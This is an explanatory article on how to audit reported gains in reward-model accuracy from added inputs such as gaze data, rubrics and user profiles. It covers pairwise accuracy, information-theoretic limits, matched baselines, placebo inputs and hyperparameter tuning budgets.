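# Auditing large reported gains in reward model accuracy from added input features

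## Reward models, pairwise accuracy and added inputs

A reward model is a machine learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to track how much people would like the answer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rely on reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The reward model learns from many thousands of these choices and then scores answers that no person has read.

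The main use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks the procedure into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Third, they let the language model write answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Another use, which takes less compute, is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

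Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that the ultimate test of a reward model is whether the language model trained with it is good. That test requires a full training run, so papers usually report a quicker measure: how often the reward model agrees with known preferences on a fixed set of comparisons. Some papers report that this agreement rises sharply when the reward model receives an input besides the text, such as eye movements, mouse movements, critiques or details about the user. It is hard to tell from the reported accuracy alone whether the new input caused the gain, partly because of how reward models learn.

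### Training on preference pairs

The training data are preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two answers, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The model is usually an ordinary language model with a small linear layer at the end, which turns the model's internal state at the last token (word piece) of the answer into a score.

Something has to connect scores to choices, and the standard connection is a 1952 model of comparisons by Bradley and Terry. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and that a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If one writes each strength as $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the score, the probability that a person picks the chosen answer over the rejected one depends only on the difference between the two scores:

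$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c}+e^{s_r}} = \sigma(s_c - s_r), \qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Training minimises the loss $-\log\sigma(s_c-s_r)$, averaged over all pairs. The loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the person's choice.

Suppose an annotator has chosen answer A over answer B, and the model at first scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.7. The difference is −0.5, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise A's score and lower B's. Once the two scores have swapped, the probability is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. If the difference grows to 3, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. The slope of the loss has a magnitude of one minus the probability, so it shrinks from 0.62 to 0.38 to 0.05 as the difference grows. Pairs that the model still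 has in the wrong order therefore have the most influence on training.

A reward model's pairwise prediction depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the prediction, as Lambert notes. An input that is identical for both answers, such as the user's age, therefore cannot improve accuracy on its own. It can help only in combination with something that differs between the answers, such as their length if older users tend to choose the shorter one.

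The loss also does not depend on why an answer was chosen. A reward model can lower it by using anything that separates chosen from rejected answers in the training data, such as correctness, length, or a pattern in an added input that is unrelated to the input's meaning.

### Pairwise accuracy and how to report it

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. For a test set $D$ of such pairs, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, write it as

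$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \mathbb{I}\left[s_c > s_r\right]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. A model that guesses gets 50%.

The formula ignores the size of the margin. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. One public reward model scored a correct answer at 4.48, a copy with one wrong word ("entanglement" for "superposition") at 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer at 4.66. The correct answer's comparison with the copy counts as a full win, although a difference of 0.01 corresponds to a Bradley–Terry probability of 0.5025. Its comparison with the longer answer counts as a full loss, although the probability is 0.455. When margins are this thin, a small change in the scores can flip a result either way, and an added input can cause such a change even if it isn't informative.

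Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 66%. That result can be correctly described as a gain of 6 percentage points, a relative gain of 10% (6 divided by 60), a 60% increase in the model's lead over guessing (from 10 points to 16), or a 15% drop in errors (from 40 in a hundred to 34). Percentage points are the safest measure for comparing papers, and a relative figure means little unless the reader knows its base.

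An accuracy gain is easier to judge as a count of test pairs. Six percentage points is 21 pairs on a test set of 350 and about 179 on a test set of 2,985. These are net counts, so a gain of 21 could mean that the new model gets 50 pairs right that the old one got wrong and gets 29 wrong that the old one got right.

The highest achievable accuracy can also be below 100%. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts it between 60 and 70% on some older preference test sets, because annotators disagree. For one of these, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement of about 63%. An accuracy of 85% on such labels would need explaining. It might be legitimate if the added input contained information about the individual annotator, but that would need to be shown.

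### Derived, recorded and supplied inputs

An added input is anything the reward model receives besides the prompt and the answer. What it could contribute depends on where it comes from.

A derived input comes from the prompt and answer alone. Predicted reading times are one example. A second model estimates how long a reader's eyes would rest on each word, without measuring any real reader, and the reward model receives these estimates along with the text.

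A recorded input is a measurement of a person, such as the actual gaze or mouse movements of someone reading the two answers.

A supplied input comes from a source outside the text, such as a user profile. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws on a bank of evaluation resources, including answer keys, evidence passages and official solutions. One system can use both supplied and derived inputs, as this one does. A checker that compares an answer with an answer key provides a supplied input, whereas a sandbox that only runs the code in the answer provides a derived one, since everything it needs is already in the text.

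This distinction matters in RLHF, where the reward model scores a stream of new answers. A program can recompute a derived input for each answer, but a person would have to read every answer to supply a recorded one. Answer keys exist for exam questions but rarely, if ever, for open-ended requests such as one to cheer up a friend.

### Five benchmarks and where scores stand

Claims about reward models usually rest on a few public test sets. The descriptions below cover what each one measures, but not their flaws, which are a separate subject.

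RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues built in 2024, was the first benchmark for reward models. Its 2,985 core pairs cover chat, harder chat, safety, and reasoning. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives a higher score to the answer verified as better.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) raises the difficulty by putting one correct answer among four, so guessing yields 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains, and most are unpublished questions from real users. One domain, Ties, is scored differently. Its questions have several equally good answers, and a model does well if it ranks all of them above the wrong ones without strongly favouring any of them.

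RM-Bench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one that contains a subtle error. In most domains, both come from the same language model. Each answer has a short version, a long version and a long formatted version. The test compares every version of the chosen answer with every version of the rejected one, making nine comparisons per prompt. The "hard" score covers the comparisons in which the rejected answer has the more attractive style.

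*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has 350 pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, one objectively correct and the other incorrect. The benchmark is designed mainly for LLM judges, which are language models that read both answers and write a verdict. A judge sees every pair twice, once in each order, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that flipped a coin each time would score about 25%, while a reward model that assigned random scores would get 50%.

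Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The accuracy calculation excludes ties. The second contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that a program can mark as right or wrong. The team also ran RLHF with several reward models to see which measures correlated with better language models after training.

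The table starts with the best reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an eight-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1 trained on text alone with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The last column gives the top scores in the comparison that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026. Those scores all belong to a weaker model from the same series, built on the language model Qwen3. The comparison does not include the Llama version.

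| Benchmark | Score by guessing | Skywork-Reward-V2 (best 8B version) | Top score in the September 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50% | 97.8 | – |
| RewardBench 2 | 25% (outside Ties) | 86.5 | 78.2 |
| RM-Bench | 50% | 96.0 | 82.6 |
| JudgeBench | 50% (25% for a coin-flipping judge) | 83.4 | 73.4 |
| PPE, human preference | 50% | 79.8 | 70.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 50% | 87.2 | 75.1 |

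LLM judges can do better still on tasks that require reasoning. Liu and colleagues list a JudgeBench score of 86.2% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its high setting. Judges seem to do worse across a wider range of material. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 21 judges on answer pairs from 17 public data sources, and their agreement with the reference labels averaged about 66%.

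Two scores on the same benchmark may also be calculated differently. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each four-answer item of RewardBench 2 into three pairs, so random guessing scores 50% rather than 25%. A model that gets 94% of these pairs right would beat all three wrong answers on 83% of items (0.94³) if its errors were independent. Real errors tend to cluster, which would raise that figure somewhat, so the gap between 94% and the 86.5% in the table could come entirely from the scoring method.

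Even when the benchmark name and protocol are the same, papers can report different scores for the same model. ArmoRM, a public reward model from 2024, scores 59.7% on JudgeBench in the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper and 53.2% in Wang and colleagues' comparison. The new model that Wang and colleagues propose scores 58.6%, which is 5.4 points above their own figure for ArmoRM but 1.1 points below the one in the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper.

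The 2024 Skywork model is the same size as the later one and also builds on Llama 3.1. It scored 64.7% on RM-Bench and 62.9% on JudgeBench, and the later model scored 31 and 20 points higher without any added input. Liu and colleagues credit mainly the amount and curation of the training pairs. If a new signal lifts a baseline from the low 60s to the low 70s, the gain may be real, but text alone can also reach that level.

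### The question for an audit

When researchers add an input to a reward model, they usually change other things too. The model may gain extra layers to process the input, more parameters, a longer training run or a fresh round of tuning. The input's values may also differ between chosen and rejected answers for reasons unrelated to what they are meant to measure, such as reading or attention. Chen and colleagues recognized this problem in their work on Skill-RM and ran ablations, which remove one component at a time. They report that the gains came from how Skill-RM selects and combines its resources, and that extra context or more tools alone would not have been enough.

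An audit of any such claim measures how much of the gain would remain if only the meaning of the new input were removed. Consider again the rise from 60% to 66% on 350 pairs. Suppose someone replaces the added input with meaningless numbers of the same shape and size, retrains the model in the same way, and gets 64%. Four of the six points remain, so they didn't depend on what the input meant. That leaves two points, or 7 of the 350 pairs, for the eye movements or the user profile to explain.

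## What new information the added input can carry

Before anyone trains a model, an auditor can write down where the added input comes from and what it could contain that is not already in the prompt and the answers. This limits the possible explanations for a gain.

The record should state what the program or person that produced the input had access to, what data the program was trained on, and whether the preference label played any part. For example, *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) uses pretrained models of eye movements to produce between one and five numbers per token. These numbers are a derived input because the models compute them from the same prompt and answer that the reward model gets.

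The information an added input can carry depends on how it was produced, so an audit needs more than the input's general name. A rubric, for example, is a list of criteria for a good answer, but people and programs produce rubrics in very different ways. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had annotators write them from the prompt alone. *CDRRM* (2026) and *OpenRubrics* (2025) describe methods that generate rubrics by contrasting chosen and rejected answers, then discard any rubric that fails to reproduce the known label. A rubric that passes this filter carries information about the label, which may be fine in training data but would be leakage on a test pair.

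### Why a derived input adds nothing for an ideal predictor

Let $X$ be everything the text-only baseline receives for a preference pair, namely the prompt and both answers. Let $Y$ be the label and $Z$ the added input. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has one bit and a certain outcome has none. The conditional mutual information $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is the amount by which $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already has $X$. It is symmetric, so one can also calculate it from the uncertainty about $Z$:

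$$I(Y;Z\mid X) = H(Z\mid X) - H(Z\mid X,Y)$$

If a program computes $Z$ from the text, then $Z=g(X)$. Knowing $X$ therefore leaves no uncertainty about $Z$, with or without the label. Both terms are zero, and so is the mutual information.

It follows that $P(Y\mid X,Z)=P(Y\mid X)$. An ideal predictor uses the true probability of each label for every text and picks the more likely one. If 70% of annotators would choose answer A in some pair, it picks A and is right 70% of the time. If a program then adds a predicted reading time of 212 milliseconds for the fourth word, the predictor still picks A and is still right 70% of the time, because the text already determined that number.

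Many derived inputs involve chance. A language model that writes critiques samples its words, so two runs on the same pair give two different critiques. Write $Z=g(X,R)$, where $R$ stands for the random draws. If $R$ is independent of the label once the text is fixed, then

$$P(Z=z\mid X,Y)=P(g(X,R)=z\mid X,Y)=P(g(X,R)=z\mid X)=P(Z=z\mid X)$$

and the mutual information is zero again. The condition fails if someone samples ten critiques and keeps the one that favours the chosen answer, because the surviving draw then depends on the label.

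This is a form of the data processing inequality, which says that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a version for classification. An ideal classifier that gets only the processed input makes at least as many errors as one that gets the original. A reward model with an added input computed from the text still gets the original text, so its ideal error rate is the same with or without the added input.

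Real preference data show how much information a processed version can lose. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted upvotes for short stories on Reddit. A model given scores on 144 criteria reached an AUC of 0.665. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random preferred story above a random non-preferred one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A model also given the full text reached 0.79, or about 0.74 after the team corrected for spurious cues.

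The argument holds only if $X$ is the input the baseline actually receives. If the baseline cuts answers off at 1,000 tokens and the feature generator receives them in full, the feature can carry information about the missing part. Giving the baseline a longer text window would provide the same information.

### Usable information

Reward models are not ideal predictors, so a derived input can raise their accuracy without adding information. Suppose half the prompts ask for an essay and half for a definition, and annotators always choose the longer essay and the shorter definition. Let $x_1$ be $+1$ for an essay request and $-1$ for a definition, and let $x_2$ be $+1$ for a long answer and $-1$ for a short one. A linear reward model computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The request is the same for both answers, so its term cancels when they are compared, and the model must always favour long answers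 or always favour short ones. Either way, its accuracy is 50%. Adding $z=x_1x_2$, which is positive when the length suits the request, raises accuracy to 100%, even though $I(Y;Z\mid X)=0$ because $z$ is computed from $x_1$ and $x_2$.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a measure that captures this. They use the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but in practice it is nearly useless for prediction. Their measure therefore starts from a family $\mathcal V$ of models that the predictor is allowed to use:

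$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that model $f$ gives to the true label, and $\varnothing$ is an empty input. The first quantity is the lowest average loss the family $\mathcal V$ can reach. The second is the usable information, which is how much the input lowers that loss compared with an empty input. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing the input can increase its usable information, as decrypting a message does.

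Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimate the quantity by fine-tuning the same language model twice, once with the text and once with an empty string, and comparing losses on held-out data. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend it to what a feature adds beyond a baseline:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y\mid X)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X,Z)$$

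One way to measure the usable information a feature adds is to train one model on the baseline together with the feature and another on the baseline together with a row of zeros, then compare their held-out losses. Papers on added inputs make much the same comparison. For a reward model, the drop in average held-out Bradley–Terry loss measures the added information in nats, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits. Suppose the added input lowers this loss from 0.62 to 0.60. The difference of 0.02 nats is about 0.029 usable bits.

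Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, found that T5-base, a small language model, could extract 0.117 bits per pair, out of a maximum of one, from a large set of Reddit preferences. Some of the remainder is disagreement between people, which no derived input can resolve. Some is probably structure in the text that T5-base failed to use, which a derived input could help with.

If a paper reports only accuracy, the loss is worth requesting too. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw usable information fall during overfitting while accuracy had barely changed, because the models assigned less probability to the correct labels long before they began to predict wrong ones.

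### Where a gain from a derived input can come from

One possible source is the data that trained the feature generator. A model of eye movements has learned from recordings of real readers, and a language model that writes critiques has learned from a very large amount of text. Once training ends, the generator's output depends only on the text it processes, so it still adds zero information beyond that text, as above. But its weights contain general regularities that a reward model trained on a few thousand pairs may lack, although an ideal predictor would have them by definition.

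A derived input can also make optimisation easier by supplying a useful pattern that the text-only model could represent but has not yet learned. It may also act as a regulariser, because noisy extra numbers make it harder for the model to memorise its training pairs, which can improve its results on new ones. Finally, the input may bring extra computation through added layers, more tokens or a second model's work. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites AlphaZero as an example of how much computation alone can produce. AlphaZero reached superhuman play using only the rules of its games and a learning algorithm, both short to write down.

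These explanations predict different things. The last row covers an input that really does carry new information.

| Source of the gain | With more preference pairs | With a stronger base model | Text-only change that should match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's training data | Shrinks | Shrinks if the base model has the same knowledge | Train on the generator's data first |
| Easier optimisation | Shrinks | Usually shrinks | Train longer, tune the learning rate |
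| Regularisation | Shrinks | May grow, since large models can memorise more | Stronger weight decay, dropout or earlier stopping |
| Extra computation | Can persist | Shrinks | Add the same layers or tokens without the feature |
| New information | Settles at a fixed size | Persists | None |

When a gain comes from regularisation, training accuracy also stays flat or drops while test accuracy rises. The gain should also persist when a meaningless placebo replaces the added input.

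The effect of more data is less simple than the table suggests. Turgeman and Tirer study a classifier that must separate two overlapping clouds of points in 2,000 dimensions. Their processing step halves the number of dimensions and keeps the direction that separates the classes. A program can learn this step from unlabeled data. They prove that, in their approximation, it lowers the error at every finite training size when the classes are balanced, and that the gain vanishes as the data grow without limit. Their formula gives these accuracies for one of the settings they simulated:

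| Training examples | Original input | Processed input |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| 1,000 | 63.7% | 67.4% |
| 10,000 | 74.0% | 75.5% |
| 100,000 | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| Unlimited | 77.3% | 77.3% |

The gain rises and then falls as the training set grows. An auditor who compared only 100 and 1,000 examples would see the gain double and might mistake that for evidence of new information. To avoid this mistake, an auditor would need to measure the gain at several training sizes, up to the largest the data allow. Turgeman and Tirer found the same rise and fall when they trained image classifiers on noisy pictures, with and without a denoiser that had learned from 15,000 other images.

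A nearly saturated benchmark causes a different problem. If the baseline already gets 97%, every gain looks small, including one from new information.

### What recorded and supplied inputs can add

The zero result does not apply to an input that depends on something outside the text. The accuracy such an input can add depends on how often it changes which answer is the better guess. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A, so the ideal text-only predictor is right 60% of the time. Suppose also that the annotators form two equal groups, and 90% of one group and 30% of the other prefer A. A predictor that is also given the group picks A for the first and B for the second, and is right 80% of the time. If the shares were 65% and 55%, the group would still carry about 0.008 bits of information about the preference, but the predictor would pick A for everyone and stay at 60%.

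The information a recorded input can add depends on whose behaviour the researchers recorded. The gaze of the annotator who chose the label may reflect that person's taste, attention or doubts about the pair. It may also simply reveal the choice, which is leakage. The gaze of a different reader, who shares only the text with the annotator, is independent of the label once the text is fixed, so an ideal predictor would gain nothing from it. It could still help a real model in the same ways as a derived input.

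The added input can also carry new information that is irrelevant to the quality of an answer. Spangher and colleagues screen their data for signals from outside the text, such as the time of day of a post. Posting time may help predict votes, but relying on it would not make a reward model better at judging answers.

### Gains from rubrics

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same judges with no rubric, with a rubric the judge wrote, and with a human rubric. The test has 1,147 pairs from existing benchmarks.

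| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

A rubric that the judge writes itself is a derived input, and the gains from it are mostly small, as expected. The five judges that start above 50% accuracy gain between 1.6 and 4.4 points. DeepSeek gains 19 points, but 11 of those only bring it up to the 50% expected from random guessing.

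The starting scores are low because of how the team selected the pairs. It kept pairs with complex prompts, flawed reasoning, or a rejected answer that looked better on the surface, for instance because it was at least 1.5 times as long as the chosen one. Gains on pairs chosen to mislead judges will probably be larger than gains on ordinary pairs.

Human rubrics add another 22 to 28 points, and extra computation does not seem to explain the gain. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, whereas increasing the number of human-written criteria from two to eight raised accuracy from 64.5% to 72.7%. In one example of what the human writers contributed, the prompt asked for generic Java code to convert SQL queries into MongoDB queries in "all the cases". The human rubric required the answer to admit that this was unrealistic, while the generated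 rubric required complete coverage and penalised the honest answer.

Even so, the human rubrics may contain nothing new for an ideal predictor. The writers saw the prompt but not the answers. If they also had no connection to the people who labelled the pairs, their rubrics are independent of the labels given the prompt and answers. In that case, the writers supply judgement that these seven models lacked and that a stronger model could learn. Until then, a system that depends on the 85% figure needs a person to write criteria for every prompt.

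### Gains from user profiles

A user profile is more likely to carry new information, because people disagree and each label records one person's preference. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 various details about users in PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people around the world that focuses on values and controversial topics. On a 15% sample of the dataset, o3 scored 62.4% without user details, 63.3% with demographics such as age and religion, and 64.2% with the user's stated requirements for the AI's style. The best combination included these requirements, the user's own weights for qualities such as factuality, and a persona that o3 inferred. With it, o3 scored 66.2%, 3.8 points higher than without user details.

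Elsewhere in the same paper, o3 without user details scores only 56.3% on PRISM. The two runs may differ in sample and prompt, but the gap between the baselines is larger than the gain.

The comparison with trained models is more revealing. All of these use the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
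| Prompted judge with the user's past choices | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model, no user information | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model with a persona | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |

P-GenRM beats the prompted judge on PRISM by 13.3 points. Ordinary training on preference pairs, without user information, accounts for 11.2 of those points. The remaining 2.1 could come from the user's history, from the analysis P-GenRM writes before scoring, or from its reinforcement learning. The main ablations remove training stages but keep the user information, so they do not isolate the effect of the history. Adding a persona to the Bradley–Terry model raised accuracy by 2.6 points on Chatbot Arena and lowered it by 0.4 on PRISM. The individual scores have standard errors of about 2 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.7 on PRISM.

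Both test sets also favour personal information by design. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) keeps only users with at least five preference pairs, prompts that a language model rated as suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed. That leaves 89 test users from Chatbot Arena and 378 from PRISM.

A persona inferred from someone's past choices is a derived input. An ideal predictor that had the history of those choices would gain nothing from the persona, so a fair baseline should receive the history too. On PRISM, the prompted judge scored 56.2% with the raw history, 54.7% with the SynthesizeMe persona, and 58.3% with P-GenRM's method of inferring a persona and criteria. The P-GenRM method therefore gains 6.3 points over using no user information and 2.1 points over using the raw history.

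## Baselines and placebo inputs

P-GenRM gained 13 points on PRISM over a prompted judge, but only about 2 over an ordinary trained reward model. The size of a gain depends on the baseline as much as on the new method, and researchers usually put more work into the new method. An auditor therefore checks the text-only baseline first, then replaces the added input with placebos to see how much of the remaining gain disappears.

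### Checking the text-only baseline

The two models should differ only in the added input. They need the same version of the same base model, the same loss and the same trainable parts. Papers do get this wrong. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) describes an example from metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. A widely cited 2017 paper used the ResNet50 network, while its competitors used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, the nearest neighbour of a bird photograph showed the same species 48.7% of the time with ResNet50 and 41.1% with GoogleNet. On photographs of cars, the figures were 43.5% and 33.9%. Much of the reported gain probably came from the choice of network.

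The baseline and the model with added features should also train on the same pairs, including after filtering. Eye trackers lose track of the eye on some trials, and researchers then drop those pairs. A baseline trained or tested on the full set is no longer comparable, and researchers have to retrain it on the remaining pairs.

Extra trainable parameters matter most when the researchers freeze the base model. If the base model's final state is a vector of 4,096 numbers, the text-only baseline trains a linear layer with 4,096 weights. A new model that also has a layer turning five eye-movement features into a vector of the same size trains another 20,480 weights and 4,096 biases, or seven times as many parameters in total. The researchers can match this by giving the baseline the same extra layer and feeding it five numbers computed from each word's ordinary embedding. If they instead train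 all eight billion parameters of the base model, the extra layer is negligible in size, although it can still affect training.

Sequence length can favour either the baseline or the new model. If the added input takes up tokens and the limit stays the same, the new model gets less of the answer than the baseline does. If the researchers raise the limit only for the new model, it may get more.

The last check is to compare a paper's baselines with scores published elsewhere. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu did this for seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, using each starting model's official scores or scores from a standardised evaluation. Most of the papers had reported much lower baselines, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the correctly evaluated starting model. This check takes an afternoon and no computing. A mismatch is a reason to look closer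 but does not by itself prove that the baseline is wrong, because published scores for the same model can differ. ArmoRM's two published JudgeBench scores, for example, are 6.5 points apart.

### Tuning budgets

Before training, researchers choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. They usually try several combinations and keep the one that scores best on validation data, which they hold back from training. The more combinations they try, the higher the best score tends to be, even if the method stays the same.

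Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for this effect. Let $V$ be the validation score of one run with randomly chosen settings, and suppose the researchers have completed $B$ such runs. The expected best score from a smaller budget of $n$ runs is approximately

$$\hat{\mathbb E}[V^*_n]=\sum_{v} v\left(\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\right)$$

where $\hat P(V\le v)$ is the share of the $B$ runs that scored $v$ or less. The best of $n$ runs is at most $v$ only if all $n$ of them are, which has probability $P(V\le v)^n$. Subtracting the probability that all of them fall below $v$ leaves the probability that the best is exactly $v$. The sum is then an ordinary average.

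Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average for budgets above one run. In effect it draws runs with replacement, so the same run can fill several of the $n$ places. Their unbiased version averages the best score over every set of $n$ different runs. Sort the scores from lowest, $V_{(1)}$, to highest, $V_{(B)}$. The run ranked $j$ is the best in $\binom{j-1}{n-1}$ of these sets, because the other $n-1$ runs must come from the $j-1$ below it. The average is therefore

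$$\hat U_n=\binom{B}{n}^{-1}\sum_{j=n}^{B}V_{(j)}\binom{j-1}{n-1}$$

Take five invented runs of a text-only reward model, with validation accuracies of 62, 64, 65, 66 and 68%.

| Tuning runs | Expected best, Dodge and colleagues | Expected best, Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 66.4% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| 5 | 67.3% | 68.0% |

If an added input is useless, runs with it have the same spread of scores as runs without it. Comparing the best of five settings with the input to a single run without it should still show an average gain of about 3 points.

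Both formulas assume that the researchers chose their settings independently and at random, so they don't apply when researchers adjust settings by hand after each result, which is common. When Tang and colleagues built 95% intervals for these curves by resampling the runs (bootstrapping), the intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20 runs. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) derives confidence bands that hold without assumptions about the shape of the score distribution, but they need many runs. In an example in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025), 48 runs gave useful bands of this kind only for budgets of up to about 8 runs. That paper proposes a model of how scores behave near the best settings, which gives useful bands for budgets beyond 48 runs.

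The tuning budget can change which method scores higher. Dodge and colleagues tuned a logistic regression and a small neural network to classify the sentiment of sentences, giving each 50 random trials. The logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and the network did with larger budgets. They also worked backward from published scores to estimate how much tuning each implied. On SciTail, a dataset of science questions, the simplest baseline's published score matched the expected result of about 2 trials, while the score of the model introduced with the dataset matched about 20.

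A comparison can still be informative when the two models get different numbers of tuning trials. A model that wins with fewer trials would also win with more, but if the model with more trials wins, the cause could be the model, the extra trials or both. The baseline should therefore get at least as many trials as the model with the added input. Even equal numbers are not always fair, because the new model often has extra settings to search, while people may have been refining the baseline's settings for years.

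Readers often lack the information to judge how thoroughly a baseline was tuned. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, Dodge and colleagues found that 74% reported the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

### Gains that shrank against better baselines

Musgrave and colleagues tested whether reported gains in metric learning held up when every method was tuned equally. Papers in the field had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. The team reimplemented it and 13 other methods, most from 2017 to 2019, and gave each the same network, 50 rounds of automated tuning and ten final training runs. The contrastive loss was the most accurate on bird photographs, at 68.1% against 67.7% for the next best method. It trailed the best method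 by 3.7 points on car photographs and 3.1 on product photographs.

Some of the low figures for the earlier baselines seem to come from a 2016 paper whose implementation used only a small fraction of the image pairs in each batch. For a related baseline, that paper also set an important hyperparameter to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Later papers mostly copied the numbers without rerunning the methods.

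Work on language models has had the same problem. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated models that other groups had trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. They used one software setup, the right prompt format and the best sampling settings for each model, and averaged ten runs on the smaller benchmarks. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15% for its OpenRS models. In the re-evaluation, these models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on the AIME 2024 competition, while their starting model scored 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Most of the other models trained from the same starting model also showed no meaningful improvement. The exception was DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025, compared with the starting model's 22.3% on AIME 2025.

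An unnoticed bug can also weaken a baseline. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, examined methods that blend supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on worked solutions, with reinforcement learning. Many papers had compared such methods with plain SFT. The team found that since September 2024, one memory-saving mode of DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, had processed each batch in several parts but updated the model using only the first. Fixing this and a smaller bug raised the SFT baseline from 48.3% to 54.0%, averaged over six benchmarks. The new methods ran in different software, so the main bug had weakened only the baseline.

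Another paper in the same group trained its SFT baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than the others used. When Limozin and colleagues reran the baseline with the other papers' settings, the new method's lead fell from 7.6 points to 2.1. The corrected standard pipeline, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, beat every published blend on the mathematics benchmarks. One blend still led on general knowledge and science, with 62.5% against 59.9%.

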